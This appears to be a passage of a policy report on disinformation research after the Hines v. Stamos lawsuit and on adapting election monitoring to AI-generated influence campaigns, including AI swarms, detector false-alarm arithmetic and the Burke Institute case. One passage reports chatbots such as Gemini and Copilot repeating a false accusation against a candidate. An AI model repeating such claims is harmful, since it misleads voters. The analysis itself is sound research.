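Hoft had more evidence. Nineteen tickets from the two projects involved The Gateway Pundit's articles or social media posts, and researchers sent some of those tickets to platforms. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026), which is openly hostile to the plaintiffs, quotes Doughty's order at length. Doughty wrote that on some tickets the defendants had recommended that platforms remove Hoft's posts, and the Fifth Circuit later repeated this in more general terms. Doughty's statement contradicts SIO's claim that the EIP never recommended what platforms should do.

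Platforms sometimes replied that they were reviewing the content or that it broke no rules. One ticket recorded that a post "was actioned," but Doughty found that none of the tickets showed what a platform had done because of a flag. Twitter suspended Hoft's account in February 2021, and the defendants said their files contained no communication with Twitter about him or his site in the period before the suspension.

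Doughty dismissed the case on July 1, 2026. He agreed with the defendants that discovery had turned up no factual basis for concluding that either project coerced a platform to censor the plaintiffs. His first order dismissed the suit with prejudice, which would have prevented Hines and Hoft from bringing it again. A second order, which gave no explanation, changed this to "without prejudice."

Hines appealed, but Hoft did not. On November 24, 2026, three Fifth Circuit judges ruled that she lacked standing for her claims against Stanford and Stamos, the only claims the ruling covered. Reason's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Lawsuit Over Facebook Removal* (2026) reproduces much of the opinion. The judges held that timing alone was too weak a link. Her lawyers suggested that undiscovered Slack or Zoom messages might hold the missing evidence, but they had never asked the district court to order Stanford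 to produce more.

DiResta (2026), in *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court*, writes that the censorship theory "has lost in every court that has examined the evidence." That omits the 2023 rulings in which Doughty and the Fifth Circuit both accepted much of the case against federal officials. Still, the defeat of the suit against the researchers seriously weakens the critics' position. They had three years, access to internal records and a judge who had once ruled in their favor, but they could not link a single restriction on either plaintiff to the projects.

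The rulings settle less about the other people whose posts the projects flagged. The appeals court never reviewed Hoft's tickets, which were the better evidence, and no court decided how closely researchers may work with officials before the Constitution applies to them. Techdirt argues that this question should never have come up, because private academics can't violate the First Amendment and have their own right to complain to a platform. That is normally correct, but private parties can become liable if they conspire with officials, and Hines and Hoft had alleged a conspiracy.

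Wayne Allyn Root, a conservative broadcaster, filed a separate suit accusing Stanford and several social media companies of colluding to suppress his posts. He dropped it in January 2026 but kept the right to refile, according to Bloomberg Law's *Conservative Radio Host Ends Suit Against Stanford, Meta, TikTok* (2026).

### What happened to SIO

The team that had led the projects had largely broken up by the time of the researchers' victory. Stamos stepped down as SIO's director in late 2023. Stanford did not renew DiResta's contract in 2024, and other staff left too. SIO ended its rapid-response work on elections after the 2022 midterms and did not take part in a 2024 effort.

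DiResta, who was both a defendant and an employee, writes that Stanford spent millions of dollars on the legal fight and then shut SIO down because of the combined lawsuits, subpoenas and political pressure. She is grateful for the legal defense but faults the university for not answering the accusations in public. In June 2024, Stanford denied that it had dismantled SIO because of outside pressure and said that the founding grants were about to run out. It said that work on child safety, an academic journal and a research conference would continue under new leadership. It also said that lawsuits and congressional investigations were chilling legitimate research.

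These accounts can be reconciled. SIO survived in name and kept some of its programs, but Stanford gave up the kind of work that had drawn the attacks. Funding may well have been the immediate reason, but a research group under subpoena is harder to fund, and the money Stanford spent on legal costs was not available for research.

The University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, a partner that faced the same accusations, kept studying election rumors and published on them through the 2024 campaign. The center had its own faculty and grants, and it could do its research without a channel to the platforms.

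*Hines v. Stamos* lasted more than three years, whereas the EIP monitored social media for about three months in 2020. A similar consortium that budgets only for its analysts could win such a lawsuit and still have to close because of the legal costs.

### The State Department policy

In July 2026, a federal judge in Washington temporarily blocked a State Department policy that the department had presented as a measure against censorship. According to Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy*, the judge found that the coalition of researchers challenging the policy was likely to show that it unlawfully targeted people for protected viewpoints and for their work on content moderation.

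The coalition had an easier link to prove than Hines did, because it was challenging the government's own treatment of researchers and did not have to show why a social media company had removed a post. The ruling was preliminary, though, and did not address whether the EIP or the Virality Project had acted properly.

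## Adapting the work to AI-generated campaigns

When an EIP analyst looked into the misleading post about marks on ballots in October 2020, the analyst could easily find other copies because people had pasted the same text. Investigators of covert campaigns also rely on repeated text, because strangers rarely keep posting identical sentences within minutes of each other. Accounts that do are probably under common control.

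AI makes similarity between accounts a weaker clue that they are coordinated. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) warns of AI swarms, groups of AI-run accounts that keep lasting identities, pursue a shared goal in varied words, and adapt to people's reactions with little human direction. An analyst who compared two such accounts might find only a shared opinion, which ordinary people with no connection to each other can also have.

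Real movements can look artificial. For example, a union might send its members suggested wording, and hundreds of them might post it the same evening. Software that searches for similarity may be more likely to flag these people than a well-run swarm. Schroeder and colleagues call this a challenge and expect attackers to make it worse by imitating genuine grassroots activity.

Swarms of this kind are still mostly a forecast. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026), Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They describe four levels of increasing autonomy. At the first, people use AI to write or translate messages. At the second, people direct sets of fake personas. At the third, AI agents adjust their messages and targets with less supervision, and at the fourth, swarms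 revise their own intermediate goals. They expect mixed teams of people and AI to be the more immediate danger.

Every covert network in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) used generative AI in some way, but Meta had not yet seen attackers use AI agents extensively at scale. A commercial operation in Israel came closest. It ran clusters of automated accounts that wrote comments to suit each post, which made its main accounts look popular.

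Meta says it can still detect campaigns from behavior and technical traces, because operators find it hard to hide every link between their accounts. But Meta's report covers only the networks it caught, so it cannot show how many it missed. Many of those traces are also invisible outside the company.

### How a good detector can flag mostly people

Suppose AI runs 1 percent of a platform's 1,000,000 accounts, or 10,000. A detector catches 95 percent of the AI accounts and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. These numbers are invented, but the detection rates would be respectable for a real detector. The detector flags 9,500 AI accounts and 19,800 human ones, so only about 32 percent of the flagged accounts are AI-run.

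This happens because people outnumber AI accounts by 99 to 1. Catching every AI account would raise the share of correct flags only to about 34 percent. Reducing false alarms matters far more. For 95 percent of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.05 percent of the people, or about 500.

If a second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, using both would leave 9,025 AI accounts and only 396 people flagged. But the mistakes would probably overlap, because the union members look suspicious whether a test compares wording or timing.

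Human reviewers could clear some of the people flagged by mistake, but 29,300 flagged accounts is about 46 times the EIP's entire in-scope caseload of 639 tickets. A monitor would do better to start from a few suspicious networks and gather several kinds of evidence about each, though most of that evidence now belongs to companies.

### Who holds the evidence

AI developers can see what users ask their models to produce, but only on their own services. They see nothing when someone runs a downloaded model on a private computer. Social media platforms see logins, devices, payments and connections among accounts. Outside researchers see public posts and websites, but fewer posts than in 2020.

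In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) began charging more than $42,000 a month for data that researchers had previously received free, according to *Flooding the Gap*, a report for the reform group Issue One (Neikrie and Keesing, 2024). Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram, in August 2024. Neikrie and Keesing describe its replacement as less powerful and open to fewer outsiders. They point to Europe's Digital Services Act, which gives vetted researchers a legal route to platform data, as a model for the United States.

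Researchers at Clemson University found a partial way around the problem. They studied 11 invented stories about Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy from the Russian campaign Storm-1516, including one that his wife had spent a fortune on Cartier jewelry. Patrick Warren, one of the researchers, explained the method in an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). The team mainly counted posts on X instead of collecting them. Almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before the story appeared, so the team could attribute the later increase to the campaign. On average, each story accounted for about 8 percent of posts about Zelenskyy in the week after it came out.

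That is a clever use of limited data, and a new monitor could copy it with few resources. But the method needs a distinctive word, so it would not work on a campaign that spread general distrust in many different phrasings, which is what researchers fear from swarms. The counts also don't show whether people believed the Cartier story, because a post mocking it would contain the same words as a post repeating it.

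### The International Burke Institute

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 25, 2026) describes a campaign that is a good test of what an outside team could see. The company had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, very likely in Russia, that promoted the International Burke Institute. The institute called itself an expert community based in Israel. It published a "sovereignty" index that favored Russia, along with reports that attacked Western governments.

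An EIP-style team would not have seen the prompts in which the operators, writing in Russian, asked ChatGPT for posts mostly in English and told it to hide any linguistic clues to their nationality.

The team could have seen the posts, which appeared on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Some came from accounts in the institute's name, and others from apparently ordinary users who posted little except its articles. But the posts typically got few views, so a team that ranked cases partly by how far they spread, as the EIP did, would have had little reason to look closely. Most of the posts would also have been out of scope because they did not concern voting.

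The website would have been the team's best chance. OpenAI checked 36 articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The site credited one, on migration, to an Australian professor of food chemistry and used her photograph. An article on Germany referred to the "Svetofor coalition," using a Slavic word for "traffic light" that a German or English writer would be unlikely to choose. A student with a search engine could have found all this. These findings would have exposed the institute's research as copied but not shown who was behind the site, because the odd translation suggests a Slavic speaker without establishing that the operation was Russian.

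The campaign's largest audience was on Telegram, where each of its channels had about 10,000 to 20,000 followers. Some channels shared the institute's posts, so outsiders could have noticed a connection. OpenAI had much stronger evidence because one user had generated logos for a dozen channels and repeatedly asked for summaries of their activity in Russian.

OpenAI shared information with Meta, which then found and removed 7 Facebook accounts, 9 Pages and 8 Instagram accounts. According to Meta, about 200 accounts followed the Pages and about 200 followed the Instagram accounts. The operators spent around $6,400 on ads, mostly in dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. Their personas included fictitious analysts and journalists who spoke to the camera in AI-generated videos. Outsiders could have watched the videos, but only Meta could examine the accounts and payments behind them.

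OpenAI found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but it could not determine their relationship to the operators. In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Jessica Brandt, who used to run the US intelligence community's center on foreign influence, writes that the institute disputed press coverage of the findings in an unsigned statement, which did not address UNICEF's denial that it was a partner of the institute.

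Anyone can check the copied articles, but the Russian origin is harder to confirm because the decisive evidence is in company records. An outside team could still have helped by documenting the fake experts and asking OpenAI and the platforms to search their own data.

### What monitors found in the 2026 midterms

Outside researchers had more success with a more visible campaign. On October 20, an account with few followers posted two fake videos on X that accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee in Texas, of misconduct. Fifteen accounts that a Clemson researcher identified as bots shared the post immediately, and three accounts with large followings spread one of the videos about 12 hours later. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reports that one video had about 857,000 views within 24 hours. By late the next day, X had suspended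 the original account and one of the large ones, and the other two had deleted their posts.

Clemson, Graphika and other groups were able to attribute the videos to Storm-1516 without a company's private records because the campaign reused its methods and some of the same influencers. Graphika judged that the videos were probably AI-generated. A new team should not leave that judgment to a chatbot. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes Brennan Center tests in which most chatbots failed to recognize AI-generated media, sometimes including media they had generated themselves.

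Chatbots also helped spread the accusation. Almost a day after the videos appeared, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim when asked about it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Google's AI Overview did the same and cited pages that did not mention the matter. A successor to the EIP would also need contacts at companies whose chatbots answer voters' questions, and to publish reliable information quickly, because a chatbot is most likely to repeat a false claim before anyone has rebutted it.

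Other foreign activity was more varied. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that Meta removed 35 accounts, some of which posed as everyday Americans and shared anti-Republican memes. Drozdiak's *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (2026) quotes an unnamed person familiar with US intelligence saying that Russia tried to discredit lawmakers who supported Ukraine, China focused on particular races, and Iran tried to undermine faith in the electoral system.

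In late October, Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said there was no sign that foreign governments could interfere with the voting itself. None of the findings shows how many votes the campaigns changed, if any. Storm-1516 continued after the election. In the interview with Jackson and Hendrix, published on December 6, Clemson's Darren Linvill said it had introduced new stories the week before.

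### Whom to warn in Washington

In 2020, the EIP sent its analysis of the fake Proud Boys emails to CISA, which passed it to the FBI. A new team would have fewer federal offices to send its findings to. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which worked against foreign propaganda, was due to close in December 2024. The Trump administration has since dismantled the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which Brandt once ran. Drozdiak, who names no replacement for either, reports that the administration considered such programs a threat to free speech.

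The FBI can still take reports of crimes, such as threatening emails to voters. CISA can still receive reports of attacks on election systems, and the 2026 consent decree does not stop it from giving companies information. Intelligence agencies still report on foreign meddling, and NPR describes a classified report that members of the congressional intelligence committees had recently seen. A fake research institute with 200 followers does not clearly fall under any of these roles.

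Federal cooperation began to decline before 2025. Neikrie and Keesing write that federal agencies had largely stopped talking to technology companies about influence operations until August 2024. Shortly before the midterms, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cited sources who said federal cooperation with states and industry was weakening. A new monitor should therefore plan to warn platforms, AI developers and state or county election offices directly, without relying on federal help.

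### The AI Influence Observatory

Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory," a network of academic groups, nongovernmental organizations and multilateral institutions. It would set common standards for evidence, give researchers controlled access to data and combine technical signals with tips from journalists, civil society and whistleblowers. An impartial international body could examine the evidence in serious cross-border incidents and publish verified reports. The observatory is still a proposal. EU DisinfoLab, a European research group, recently held a webinar on it that covered a shared classification scheme, a collection of cases and simulations of swarms.

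A monitor adapted to AI-generated campaigns would look at coordination and provenance (who or what is behind an account) instead of judging whether posts are true. This would have helped the Virality Project avoid some of its worst controversies. Martin Kulldorff gave his opinion on vaccines under his own name, so a monitor looking for hidden coordination would have had no reason to report him. The same rule would also have excluded most of the EIP's work on the stolen-election narrative, because its leading promoters spoke openly too. Anyone who thinks that narrative was the main danger in 2020 will consider this a serious loss.

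The new focus has its own problems, because coordination is a normal part of politics and campaigns may lawfully use AI. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million by October 2026. The figure for the 2024 cycle was $50,000. Some of the ads were grossly misleading, but a candidate who openly pays for such an ad is not running a covert campaign.

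Ordinary citizens use AI too. Schroeder and colleagues accept that AI tools could help people with little time or limited language skills take part in politics, if they disclose the tools and do not impersonate anyone. Cases are harder to judge when real people post AI-written messages supplied by an organizer, which Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues call "cyborg" propaganda. Campaigns have long given volunteers scripts, and it is not obvious when the practice becomes deceptive. Stricter identity checks would not settle that question, and they could expose dissidents who need to remain anonymous.

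A workable rule would require evidence both that accounts misrepresent who is speaking and that someone is secretly controlling several of them. AI use alone would not count. People would still argue over borderline cases, but the monitor would no longer have to decide who is right about vaccines.

The proposal could also revive the dispute over government ties. Schroeder and colleagues want regulators to be able to use the observatory's findings for enforcement and sanctions, and at one point they call on governments to launch it. An American member would then face much the same questions about its independence that the EIP faced. Releasing its findings to everyone at once, with no private channel to officials, would reduce that risk.

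### Monitors that already exist

Companies have the best access to evidence for threat reports, as in the Burke case. But a company chooses what to investigate and publish, and it has reasons to avoid embarrassing itself or angering a government. Outsiders can check only part of the work, although Meta shares some technical indicators. The reports are also poorly timed for elections. Meta used to publish them every quarter, but its August 2026 report mainly covered the first half of the year, so it is little help to a county clerk who needs to know about current campaigns in October.

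Brandt wants AI developers to publish threat reports regularly, as social media companies have learned to do. These reports would give researchers more leads, but the companies would still be reporting on themselves. The same is true of Meta's regular public reports under the EU's disinformation code, which describe, among other things, a covert operation in Poland and Belarus that Meta disrupted in late 2025.

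University groups and commercial research firms are more independent of the platforms and were fast enough to be useful in the Talarico case, but their access is limited and they work mainly from public material. Academics answer to peer reviewers and can publish their methods, as the Clemson team did, while commercial firms are partly accountable to their clients, who may not want everything made public. An EIP-style consortium could pool the groups' evidence and agree on a standard of proof.

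### What to keep and what to change

Much of the EIP's procedure would still be useful, including the ticket system and the separation of first review from deeper assessment. The biggest change is that a ticket would describe a network of accounts instead of a rumor.

| Step | What carries over | What must change |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Written categories that exclude general political argument | Cover accounts that hide who controls them, not AI use or false claims as such |
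| Intake | A public tip line and analysts who know particular communities | Add leads from AI developers and stop taking lists of posts from political parties |
| Judgment | Archived evidence and review by senior analysts | Require several kinds of evidence for each network and measure false alarms |
| Notification | The company decides what to do | Include AI developers, make no recommendations to remove posts, and log every reply |
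| Publication | Rapid public updates and a full final report | Publish the evidence, the level of confidence and any corrections |
| Governance | Several partners with different skills | Form a legal entity, ban dual roles with government, and budget for lawsuits |

In the Burke case, the first lead came from an AI developer, but monitors could also send leads to developers. A monitor that noticed the copied articles could ask several developers whether their users had been promoting the site. The developers would not have to hand over private prompts. It would help if they said only that they had found and banned related accounts, though the monitor should tell readers that it could not verify this.

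Some flagged accounts will belong to real people, who need a way to object. Schroeder and colleagues would require companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for signs of coordinated deception, and to have a process for correcting mistakes. A notice could also name any outside group whose report contributed to the decision. Naming the group would make it easier to sue, since Jill Hines lost largely because she could not connect Facebook's action to the researchers. But it would also let a wrongly flagged person complain to the group that made the mistake.
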